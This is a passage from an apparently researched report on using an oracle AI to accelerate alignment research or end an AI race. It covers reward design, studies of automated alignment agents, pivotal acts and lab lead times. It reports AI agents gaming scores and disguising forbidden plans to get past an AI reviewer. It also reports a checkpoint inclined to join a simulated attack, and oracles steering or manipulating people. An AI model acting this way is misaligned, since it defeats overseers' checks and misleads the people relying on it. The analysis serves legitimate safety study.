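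Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when erasure hides both its answer and the answers to all the subquestions. This removes the incentive to manipulate the person, but it makes rewards very rare. With an erasure rate of 5% and three subquestions, the oracle would be rewarded once in 160,000 attempts on average. Dai added that people would then have to work through the entire tree by hand, which would be impractical, so the oracle would have no useful result to predict. He didn't see what amplification added over asking what people would write if they thought for a while.

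Another repair subtracts the average penalty on the other questions in the tree, so that the oracle's copies cannot all gain by cooperating. Hubinger pointed out that this does not change ordinary training, because the amount subtracted does not depend on the answer being scored. He accepted that the whole proposal works only if the holder can reliably produce a system with the specified goal.

### Choosing what to work on

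A low-bandwidth oracle can help people choose research, though it cannot write it. In Armstrong's funding question, for example, the oracle names one of a million safety projects, and judges compare that project with another chosen at random. This lets the holder score the oracle's choice without funding all million projects.

This score counts only how often the chosen team wins, so it can favour dependable work over important work. For example, one team might be sure to do better than 95% of the others, while a more ambitious team has a 20% chance of solving alignment and otherwise achieves nothing. The dependable team would beat a random rival 95% of the time, and the ambitious team would do so about 20% of the time. The oracle would therefore name the dependable team, though the holder might well prefer the ambitious one. Rewarding the size of the win would help, but the judges would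 then have to agree on how much more a solution is worth than a good paper.

In another entry, the oracle ranks a list of a million experiments. A program picks three at random, people carry them out without seeing the ranking, and experts rank the three by how much practical knowledge they produced. The oracle is rewarded only if it ranked them in the same order, which a random ranking would do one time in six. The program then reveals the oracle's top ten experiments, in random order, and deletes nearly everything else.

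The experts cannot favour the oracle's choice because they do not know what it is. The entrant also noticed that people could run the three experiments before switching the oracle on, as long as it could not learn the results. A year-long experiment would then use up none of the six-month lead. But ten names from a list of a million carry about 178 bits, so the oracle could send a longer message this way than by naming one team.

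Dai proposed a quicker exercise that might take an afternoon, in which the oracle is asked for the most overlooked comment on LessWrong. Judges score the chosen comment and a few random ones without knowing which one the oracle chose. The oracle's reward is the judges' average score for its comment minus the votes the comment had already received.

### Answers that do not depend on their effects

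People on LessWrong have argued that alignment research is a comparatively safe thing to ask for, because the right answer need not depend on what happens after people read it. If the holder asks whether a particular training method ever rewards a system for deceiving its users, the answer is the same whether or not people read it, and the oracle can find it without considering how they will react. But if the holder asks what to publish to make rival companies slow down, the best answer is whatever text has that effect, so an oracle that answers well must search for text that influences people.

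I find this distinction useful, but it depends on how answers are scored as well as on the question. If the holder asks about the training method and rewards the oracle when reviewers like its answer, the oracle is rewarded for its effect on readers, even though the question was about a technical fact. Dai's forum entry avoids this because the votes that determine the reward come from people who have not read the oracle's answer.

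The answer to the low-bandwidth funding question, by contrast, could be self-fulfilling. If the oracle is famous for being right, the best researchers may want to join whichever team it names, and that team may win for this reason alone. Questions about what research to do next generally have this problem. Although they sound technical, the best answer depends on what people will do with it.

A participant in the same discussion raised a more basic objection, fearing that an oracle able to design a fusion power plant would already anticipate obstacles and revise its plans as well as an agent could. On this view, the danger comes from the system's reasoning, and careful questions do not remove it. That seems right for an oracle with hidden goals, which could include something harmful in its answer to any question. Technical questions mainly protect a holder whose oracle has no such goals,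 because they give it no reason to steer people.

### The limits of predicting people

If the world's researchers are going to fail, an accurate prediction of their work will describe the failure. The holder can ask for a longer period of work, or ask repeatedly, but this increases the danger that the answer comes from a hostile AI through the bucket chain. The holder can also ask about a world in which the researchers succeed. If their chance of success is 1 in 32, the oracle must describe a fairly unlikely future. If it is one in a million, most futures in which alignment research appears to succeed may involve strange events, and few may contain useful research. Asking an oracle for alignment research therefore helps most when people are already close to a solution.

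The scoring also favours typical work. If there is a 5% chance that somebody will publish a breakthrough next month, an oracle rewarded for resembling the month's best posts will usually score higher by leaving the breakthrough out of its prediction. The holder could instead draw 100 predictions at random, and about five would contain the breakthrough. But someone would have to recognise those five, and reading more predictions increases the chance of reading one that a hostile AI wrote.

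An oracle that predicts what people would write will repeat their mistakes, even if it has the information to correct them. It might be able to detect that a popular theory of alignment is wrong, but if researchers would have spent the month defending that theory, an accurate prediction of their work will include the defense. Hubinger's amplification and William_S's plan criticism are meant to extract information that the oracle has and people lack, but both rely more heavily on people's judgement of its answers.

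### Research that looks sound

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anybody. The paper is about agents, but much of its argument also applies to an oracle.

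In one proposed programme, each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is scheming, defined as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Some of the work, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success, but other parts depend on judgements that people tend to get wrong. For example, researchers cannot safely give a superhuman system the chance to do serious harm, so they have to test it in artificial settings and judge how well the results predict its behaviour in real ones.

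Combining the results is another such judgement. Suppose a misaligned system has a 10% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 2% chance that all five rely on the same false assumption, and the system passes them all when they do, its chance rises to about 2%. That is 2,000 times as high, although its chance of passing any single test is still 10%.

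Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find:

- Training rewards research that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that do not resemble human mistakes.
- Copies of one system share its training and are likely to make the same errors.
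- The quantity of research makes connections between its errors harder to spot.
- Some arguments may be impossible for people to follow.

In most sciences, later experiments expose a mistake. In alignment, the mistake may lead somebody to deploy a dangerous system first.

An oracle that predicts what particular researchers would write avoids some of these difficulties. It is rewarded for resembling their work, so training does not push its errors towards the ones they overlook, and people should be able to follow its arguments. But the holder gets nothing better than human research. An oracle rewarded for research that experts approve of may do better, but all five reasons then apply. The contest entries face the same trade-off.

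### From a method to a safe system

Even a correct alignment method reduces the risk only if somebody uses it. The holder could use it to build the next system, which requires nobody else's agreement but has to fit into the same six months as the research. Publishing the method is quicker but leaves every other developer to decide whether to use it. If there are ten capable developers and each independently has a 90% chance of applying the method properly, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. Developers are more likely to adopt a method that is cheap and does not make their systems less useful. The method must also work on those systems, which may be quite different from the oracle that helped to find it.

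### What AI researchers can do so far

Several studies from 2026 show how well current systems do alignment research. The most encouraging is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five agents. Each team worked on one of ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) or helping with disguised harmful requests.

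Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the failure. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. Each method's score depended on how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfection it closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero overall. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

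For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

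That comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues present the result as evidence that AI can supply promising methods for people to refine. Anthropic announced the study under a bolder title than the paper's, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

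A smaller experiment was closer to what the holder would need. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts by Sonnet, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples, so other developers could adopt a method like this cheaply. But the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

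The researchers found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Results were much worse when the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the language model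 and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference, with 6 as the top score.

The authors scored one paper 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals for detecting a change in the data and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Both stopped with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

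This is a small study, and the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also say that members of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To check whether the software around the model had caused the mistakes, they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. This second agent used real data where the first had mostly used artificial examples, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

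The two studies used the same model, so the difference between them probably has more to do with who decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a score to improve, and the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role when agents create new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He thinks AI could take over much of the work of running alignment experiments without taking over the design of the measures, which he groups with the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for.

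Existing measures can miss serious problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version of a model, saved during training, that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's automated evaluations had not detected that it was severely misaligned. In a test in *Aligning Autoresearch*, current AI agents also could not reliably find where another AI had cheated to get a good score.

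Progress on alignment may also fall behind progress on capabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that systems trained on tasks with checkable answers may get better at improving AI capabilities than at making AI safe. In a filing quoted in the November newsletter *AI #193*, Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If capabilities improve that quickly, a method that works on the holder's system in the first month may not work on the systems that exist in the sixth.

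### From agents to an oracle

All the systems in these experiments are agents that write code, run it, look at the result and decide what to try next. The holder of an oracle would have to give those jobs to people, or to ordinary software that people control, so the results do not apply directly to an oracle. The oracle would also be far more capable than these systems, and might not share their poor judgement.

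The largest loss would be speed. The agents in Chen's study found their best methods by trying about 150 for each failure. If the holder's staff spent an hour reading the code for each method before running it, 150 methods would take one person nearly four working weeks. A six-month lead leaves time for this, at least for problems where each experiment takes 30 minutes. Running the code unread would be faster, but it would give the oracle direct control of a computer.

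Other findings are more favourable to a confined system. Chen and colleagues detected no loss of performance when they removed the agents' internet access. Without the literature survey, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When the agents could not read each other's results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each comparison used only one run, so the numbers are uncertain, but they suggest that a good collection of papers and past results may be enough. The holder can supply both without connecting the oracle to a network.

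Chen and colleagues also suggest training a system to forecast whether an untested method will work. This is a good question for a counterfactual oracle. The holder supplies the method, and the oracle predicts its score. If erasure hides the prediction, people run the experiment and get the true score within hours. The result does not depend on who reads the forecast. Staff can also compare many ideas and run only the promising ones. As with plans that fool the cameras, though, choosing the best of a very large number of forecasts would favour methods that exploit faults in the tests.

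An oracle could also review research instead of producing it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the papers' original authors. The agents needed to start again, but they mostly responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims. With an oracle as the reviewer, people would decide how to respond. But the quality of the AI reviewers is unclear. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and since both papers deserved rejection, the experiment cannot show whether it would have recognised a good one.

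## Asking the oracle how to stop other dangerous AI

Alignment research reduces the risk only from developers who use it. The holder could instead ask the oracle for a strategy or technology that prevents other people from building dangerous AI. If that worked, it would stop even careless developers in other countries, whether or not anybody had solved alignment.

A writer on LessWrong thought it an excellent plan to "build an oracle and ask it" how to avoid the risk from other people's agents. The writer suspected that people who dismiss oracles conflate two claims, that a safe oracle is hard to build and that somebody else will build an agent anyway. If only the second claim is true, the holder can ask the oracle what to do about other people's agents. One reply cited an argument that agents will outperform any system limited to answering questions, because they can act and learn from the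 results. The writer answered that this would make it hard to finish an oracle before somebody else finishes an agent, but that this is a different problem from oracles being unsafe. This report assumes that one actor has a six-month lead, which removes the difficulty while the lead lasts.

### What counts as a pivotal act

An action that achieves this is called a pivotal act. The term comes from Arbital, which defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes this definition and explains that the term is "guarded", meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and shouldn't. The post's author suspects that most people learned the term from context without reading the definition. The term used to cover catastrophes too, but since late 2021 researchers have used it only for good outcomes.

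The definition comes with a comparison to a deck of cards, in which a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that turns out badly. Somebody deals until an ace appears. A card that raises the chance that this ace is red from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal either.

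One proposed pivotal act is to have an AI build a machine that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In six months, each copy would have 5,000 years to think, for a total of 250,000 years across the group. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be short of time. The proofs-only oracle described earlier would help mathematicians, who have many other sources of help, but it would not be a pivotal act because the race to build AI would continue as before.

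People on LessWrong have noticed that the term has two uses. Some apply it to anything that greatly improves the odds, and others only to an act that ends the time pressure from competing projects. A holder with six months needs to know which kind of act the oracle's answer describes, because if it only improves the odds, other projects may still be racing when the lead ends.

Ending the race would be a large undertaking. One commenter pointed out that winning over the few leading companies would not be enough if any firm that can attract investors could build general AI. If the method were easy, the plan might require stopping anyone with a good graphics card and access to published research.

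### The shortage of harmless plans

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon, retells a conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, about asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. The list is dangerous even before any machine has chosen or done anything. Most of the plans near the top involve gathering resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. Most ways of gathering power are bad for people, since human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by chance.

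Having people read the plans and reject the harmful ones would work only if they could tell which ones are harmful, and Raemon doubts that they could. They would also have to read a great many plans. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding that about half are reasonable. If only one working plan in a million were harmless, 100 plans would have about a 0.01% chance of including a harmless one.

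This calculation assumes that the oracle is equally likely to produce any working plan. But an oracle that predicts what a human planning team would write would mostly produce plans that resemble the ones people already make. The argument applies better to an oracle that searches for the plan most likely to succeed. A holder who wants better plans than humans would write has a reason to use that kind.

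Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that the argument proves too much, because the reasoning is the same if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs win without seizing power. The argument may also fail for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Ngo granted that it might hold for taking over the galaxy. He wanted a reason to count curing cancer, or solving alignment, among the dangerous tasks.

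Several people answered that chess is safe because the program can only move pieces. If the oracle could instead suggest anything that improves the odds of winning, it might tell the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that the player knew about his affair, and would lose on purpose. On this view, a task is more dangerous the harder it is and the more closely it is tied to the rest of the world.

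Ngo hoped that the first system able to do some pivotal task would not be much of an agent. Evolution shaped humans to compete for resources far more than to do mathematics, so a machine might overtake people at science while remaining worse than them at taking power. This is more encouraging for an actor who wants alignment research than for one who wants to stop every rival. Rivals would resist, and planning to overcome that resistance is close to the skill Ngo hoped the machine would lack.

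### Plans that cannot be written in advance

A sceptic commented under Raemon's post that even an oracle with no wish to harm anyone could not provide a complete plan, because the world is too large and chaotic. A chess player can't write down every move at the start of a game, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies. The steps of a scientific project similarly depend on earlier results, and a surprising result may also force the researchers to rethink the concepts that the plan was written in.

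Suppose a plan takes 26 weekly steps, each with four possible outcomes. There are about 4.5 quadrillion possible sequences of outcomes, and a complete plan would need instructions for all of them, although the holder will live through only one. A person or machine that can think about each outcome as it arrives needs to deal with only 26, which is why the sceptic described reasoners as a way of compressing plans.

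According to the sceptic, a request for a pivotal plan can end in four ways:

1. The oracle reports that it found no plan.
2. The oracle runs out of memory or time.
3. The oracle gives a plan that involves running a reasoner, which adapts as events unfold.
4. The oracle asks for observations as they come in and returns only the next action each time, which people will usually be unable to understand.

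The sceptic considered the oracle useless if it finds no plan or runs out of memory. If the plan includes a reasoner, the holder has to align that reasoner. If the oracle chooses each action as events unfold, the holder has to align the oracle itself, and calling it an "oracle" only makes people feel safer than they are. The sceptic conceded that a huge amount of fast trial and error might produce something like a cure for cancer without any such reasoner, but knew of no pivotal act that looked so easy.

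If the oracle is honest, the answer "no plan found" may be more useful than the sceptic allowed, because the holder can then stop looking for a plan and spend the rest of the six-month lead on alignment research.

The oracle runs out of memory only if the plan has to cover everything that might happen. A shorter plan could cover only the most likely result each week. If that result comes up 95% of the time, the plan has about a 26% chance of lasting all 26 weeks. Covering two results a week, which together occur 99% of the time, raises the chance to about 77% but requires instructions for 67 million sequences.

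People in the discussion tested this idea by asking whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. One of them assumed that the beginner could memorise 1,000 moves, and looked for lines of play in which Carlsen had little choice. Even if each move in a 40-move line were 98% certain, the whole line would come up only about 45% of the time. If Carlsen suspected what was going on, he could play a few slightly inferior moves to reach positions the book didn't cover. Rivals who learned of a plan to stop them could also act in ways the plan didn't cover, and they would have more options than a chess player.

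Others thought the book could teach better principles instead of particular moves. Beginners already learn rules such as capturing towards the centre, and an oracle might find a hundred more that are as useful and easy to remember. One participant doubted that a reader could learn much faster from perfect material, but changed their mind after hearing about research on "machine teaching", which studies how to choose the best examples for a learner. They had suggested that if such a book were possible, an oracle might also be able to write a book that made people much better at AI safety research.

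How far rules can replace a reasoner depends on the task. In *dxu's shortform*, the LessWrong user dxu points out that a few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly without looking ahead. As the environment becomes more complicated, it gets easier to describe the desired outcome than to list the steps that lead to it, and a system that searches for ways to reach the outcome starts to outperform rules. Nobody knows exactly how complicated the environment must be for this to happen, and in practice a mixture of rules and search often works best. dxu nevertheless thinks there is already enough real-world evidence that long-term goals of the kind AI companies pursue will need such a search.

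This problem affects technologies less than strategies. A fixed plan for persuading twenty governments would soon be out of date because it depends on what each government does, while instructions for building a better lock don't depend on what burglars do next week. The holder may therefore do better to ask for something that people can build, although engineering can also bring surprises.

The sceptic asked how, if an oracle proposes a new reasoner with a simple design and a clearly stated purpose, it solved the alignment problems that people find so hard, and why anyone should believe that its solution is correct. The sceptic also expected clean designs to be harder to find than messy ones, so that somebody would have built a dangerous messy system years before any oracle could describe a clean one. Somebody replied by imagining a world where alignment is only slightly too hard for a small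 group of people, and where a mediocre AI finds a clean design that companies never had a commercial reason to look for. They added that they believed this less after writing it down.

Humans could also do the reasoning. Under such a plan, the holder's staff would run an experiment, think about the result and decide what to do next. This needs no new AI, and the oracle would still help by giving them a much better plan than they could have made themselves. The sceptic doesn't list this option, presumably because people who could carry out a pivotal act using their own reasoning would not need an oracle. People would be slower than an AI, and they would need a plan they could repair when it went wrong.

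If the staff go back to the oracle after every surprise, they are using it to choose each action. One commenter saw nothing wrong with asking, at each point, which action would best achieve some goal. The commenter quoted Paul Christiano, who doubts that a system must have that goal to answer such questions well, since it could just as readily answer them about a different goal. The holder could make it less likely that the system has the goal by training it on short-term judgements. For a six-month task, a person would look at one hour of the system's work at a time and rate how promising it seemed. The system would then have an incentive to earn a good rating for that hour, and little incentive to influence what happened six months later.

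The drawback is that the system learns to do what looks promising. The commenter accepted that such a system might perform far worse than one trained on final results, but thought this was unclear. They compared the system to a company, which can pursue a distant goal even if most of its employees don't care about that goal. Someone objected that the employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who in turn want to satisfy their own bosses. The commenter agreed, but replied that the danger depends on how far into the future such goals extend.

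Asking for one action at a time also fits badly with the safest oracle designs. If a counterfactual oracle hides 5% of its answers and the holder asks for one decision a week, there is a 74% chance that at least one answer will be hidden over the six months. The staff would have to guess that week's action or wait.

### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues more generally against using a limited system this way. He notes that nobody in his community has managed to name a "pivotal weak act", and concludes that there is none. Such an act would have to require so little from the AI that the AI is safe without further work, yet be powerful enough to stop any other general AI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people cannot already do, or there would be no reason to wait for AI.

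An oracle is an attempt to build an AI that is limited, safe, and powerful enough to stop other dangerous AI. Safe, limited systems are easy to find, such as a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Yudkowsky's usual example of a powerful enough act is burning all GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. He has said he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

The sceptic's evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and failed to find one. As with his claim about checkable answers, the holder could use the oracle to continue the search, but would then have to check what it proposed. Someone in the chess discussion was more hopeful than he was that an AI could make a pivotal act possible just by finding patterns people have missed, without planning anything. If nobody can name a weak pivotal act because it depends on an unknown fact about chemistry or computing,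 a question-answering AI is a sensible tool for finding that fact.

### How rivals react to the plan

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts Yudkowsky's claim about weak acts but rejects the conclusion that some AI project should prepare a strong one. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers a hypothetical institution that plans to use general AI to forcibly shut down every other general AI project. He counts a shutdown as forcible even if nobody is hurt. He thinks the arguments for such a plan are flawed and that adopting one harms the institution, and he adds that successful AI companies do not seem to have adopted one.

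Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a laboratory's plan to burn everybody's GPUs would intensify the race it was supposed to end, long before the laboratory acted. Other laboratories would fear that this laboratory would destroy the world by mistake, so they would become more desperate to get there first and carry out a pivotal act of their own.

The formula from the beginning of this report shows how much this could matter. With the same figures and a 2% chance that using the oracle directly causes the catastrophe, the total risk is 16.7%, so the plan seems worthwhile. But if frightened rivals take more chances, and the risk after a failed plan rises from 20% to 25%, the total risk rises to about 20% and the holder has gained nothing.

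A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that Critch had shown only that acting alone brings difficulties, not that they are worse than the difficulties of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective pivotal act together. Critch replied that the commenter was still judging the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it, and that nobody can build a project capable of such an act without spreading fear and panic along the way.

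The holder of an oracle could try to avoid this by keeping its question secret, as the commenter of January 2018 believed oracle researchers had done with their aims, but the secret would be hard to keep. A company that owns a question-answering machine looks less threatening than one that is training many agents, but employees leak secrets, and rivals who knew that the oracle existed could guess what its holder would ask. Once they suspected a secret plan, the holder would have trouble proving that there was none.

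Critch would rather aim for a pivotal outcome from many institutions and countries acting together. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he admits that this requires solving many coordination problems and does not promise that humanity will manage it. He thinks it safer mainly because of how laboratories and armed forces would treat one another in the meantime. The process can also proceed piece by piece.

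### Heroic acts and ordinary safety

Some people on LessWrong would like to drop the term "pivotal act". One critic argued that it pushes people towards heroic single actions, though people rarely make complicated systems safe that way. A nuclear power station is safe because engineers have worked on a large share of the things that could go wrong and added layers of protection to keep one failure from leading to the next. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody would design a safety programme around that. The critic also challenged defenders of the term to name a pivotal act from the last three billion years.

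A defender replied that history is a poor guide because general AI would be new, with its own causes and effects. If this is the rare case in which a single action is needed, a rule against heroism would not help anyone recognize it. The defender also valued concreteness, since a vague process may seem more promising than a particular act only because nobody has examined it closely enough to find its flaws. Another participant agreed with the critic about the word but wanted to keep the question behind it, because many AI safety proposals sound helpful, yet even all of them together might not end the dangerous period.

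Layers of protection work less well against repeated attempts. Suppose there are four independent safeguards, each of which stops 70% of the dangerous AI projects that reach it. A single project has a 0.8% chance of getting past all four, but if a hundred projects try, the chance that at least one gets through is about 56%. Unlike the safeguards at a power station, these would face many projects run by strangers, some of whom would be looking for ways around them. More layers would help, and so would reducing the number of projects, which is the main aim of a pivotal act.

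The argument continued under Critch's second post, where one commenter said that the definition of a pivotal act rules out asking which small changes would together shift the balance. They put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act turns out to be the solution at about 2% to 5%. Another commenter disagreed and thought most of humanity's hope lay in a pivotal act. They compared it to a key for a particular lock, and denied that it was a desperate gamble made because things already look bad.

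That commenter did not object to gradual processes and wanted people to look for less destructive acts, such as running fast copies of the best human thinkers to monitor AI projects. They objected to the suggestion that people should be ashamed to discuss pivotal acts at all. They also distinguished two meanings of "safer". When the American drug regulator blocked early Covid-19 tests, it reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A holder who declines to act may likewise be less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to suffer one.

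### Smaller defences

The holder could ask for many modest improvements instead of one decisive "pivotal act", an idea Christiano called misguided in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He expected aligned AI to shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, giving people convincing demonstrations of the risk, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI could otherwise exploit to grow. Readers of a related post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested better computer security, to keep rogue systems away from weapons and money, and stronger protection against biological attack.

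An oracle is well suited to finding software faults. The holder supplies a program, the oracle points to a line, and engineers try the attack on an isolated copy, so they can check the answer without trusting the oracle. Each answer is also useful on its own. But the faults still have to be repaired. If a computer has ten serious faults and developers successfully repair each with a probability of 90%, about 65% of such computers will still have at least one, even if every owner installs every repair. In the meantime, anyone who obtains the list of faults, including the holder, can use it to attack computers.

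With biodefence, most of the delay comes after the oracle answers. It might design a vaccine, an air filter or a test for unknown germs on the first day, but people would still have to try it out, build factories and distribute the product. Much of that work could take longer than the six-month lead. A good filter works against many germs, so the oracle's holder does not need to know which one an attacker would choose. Biodefence and better software remove some of the ways a dangerous AI could do harm, but they don't stop anybody from building one, and a capable enough system may find other ways.

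A way to verify a treaty would come closer to stopping the projects themselves, and would partly answer the earlier objection that nobody could enforce a ban. An oracle could look for a method, perhaps related to interactive proofs, that lets a country show what its large data centres are doing without revealing its secrets. Such a method would help governments that want an agreement but do not trust each other. It would not stop a government that refuses to sign, and small computers would remain hard to find.

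In his second post, Critch gives an "AI immune system" as an example of a less unilateral outcome. The whole internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to physically disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that this sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that honest answers would describe something like a world dictatorship. He also asked whether "more secure" meant that nobody could break in at all, even by exploiting physical faults in the chips.

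Yudkowsky's questions apply most strongly to the pulse network, which serves as a pivotal act. Repairing software requires no power over other countries, and it frightens rivals less. Suppose a repair programme has a 90% chance of lowering the risk from 20% to 17%, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. The total risk is then about 17.4%. This is slightly worse than the pivotal plan's 16.7% in the earlier example, but clearly better than the 20% that the same plan reaches once it has frightened everyone else.

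## How long one actor stays ahead and what fits in that time

The holder has to act on the oracle's answers before somebody else has a similar oracle, whether it asks for software repairs or for a way to shut down every rival. The commenter of January 2018 allowed six months for this. Nobody has built such an oracle, so how long one company would be the only holder hasn't been measured. But several organisations track which company has the strongest ordinary AI model and how soon others match it, and their figures are the best available check on the six months.

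### Leads between companies

Of the 18 AI models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index between March 2023 and June 2026, only GPT-4 stayed ahead for six months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates the index by combining results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a single score. In 2026 it listed every model since GPT-4 that scored higher than all earlier ones when it came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024. The next 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

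Companies stay ahead for longer than models do, because a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini, and the two together led for 194 days. Four more OpenAI models led in turn from April to November 2025, for 216 days in total. By this count, a single company has led for just over six months at least twice since GPT-4.

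During both leads, at least one other company had a model at about the same level as OpenAI's. GPT-5, which took the lead in August 2025, scores 150.0 on the index. xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, scores 147.1, and the margins of error overlap. Most people with a question for GPT-5 could probably have got about as good an answer from another company's model. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was only 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and both scores were uncertain by several points.

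When the gaps are this small, it can be hard to tell who is leading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. In Epoch's June edition of the index, Gemini scores 155.1 and Codex 155.9, so Gemini never led. But an edition from a few weeks earlier put Gemini ahead, 156.6 to 155.9.

An actor would need a much wider gap to be the only one with an oracle for six months. If two developers improve at the same rate, the follower's delay in reaching any given level is the gap between their scores divided by that rate. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the top score rose by 11.3 points in eight and a half months, or about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, a six-month lead would require a gap of about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

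### How soon anyone can have the same ability

The holder's position gets much worse once somebody releases a similar system with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once they are public, the developer cannot take them back, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent leading model that was not clearly better than it. To allow for error, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average gap grows to six months if catching up requires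 the open-weight model to have the higher actual score.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

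Other comparisons give longer leads. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in May 2026 that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, based on tests in five subject areas. Epoch's index gives a similar gap, with V4 Pro scoring slightly below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Yet on AISI's short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a model only five months older. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

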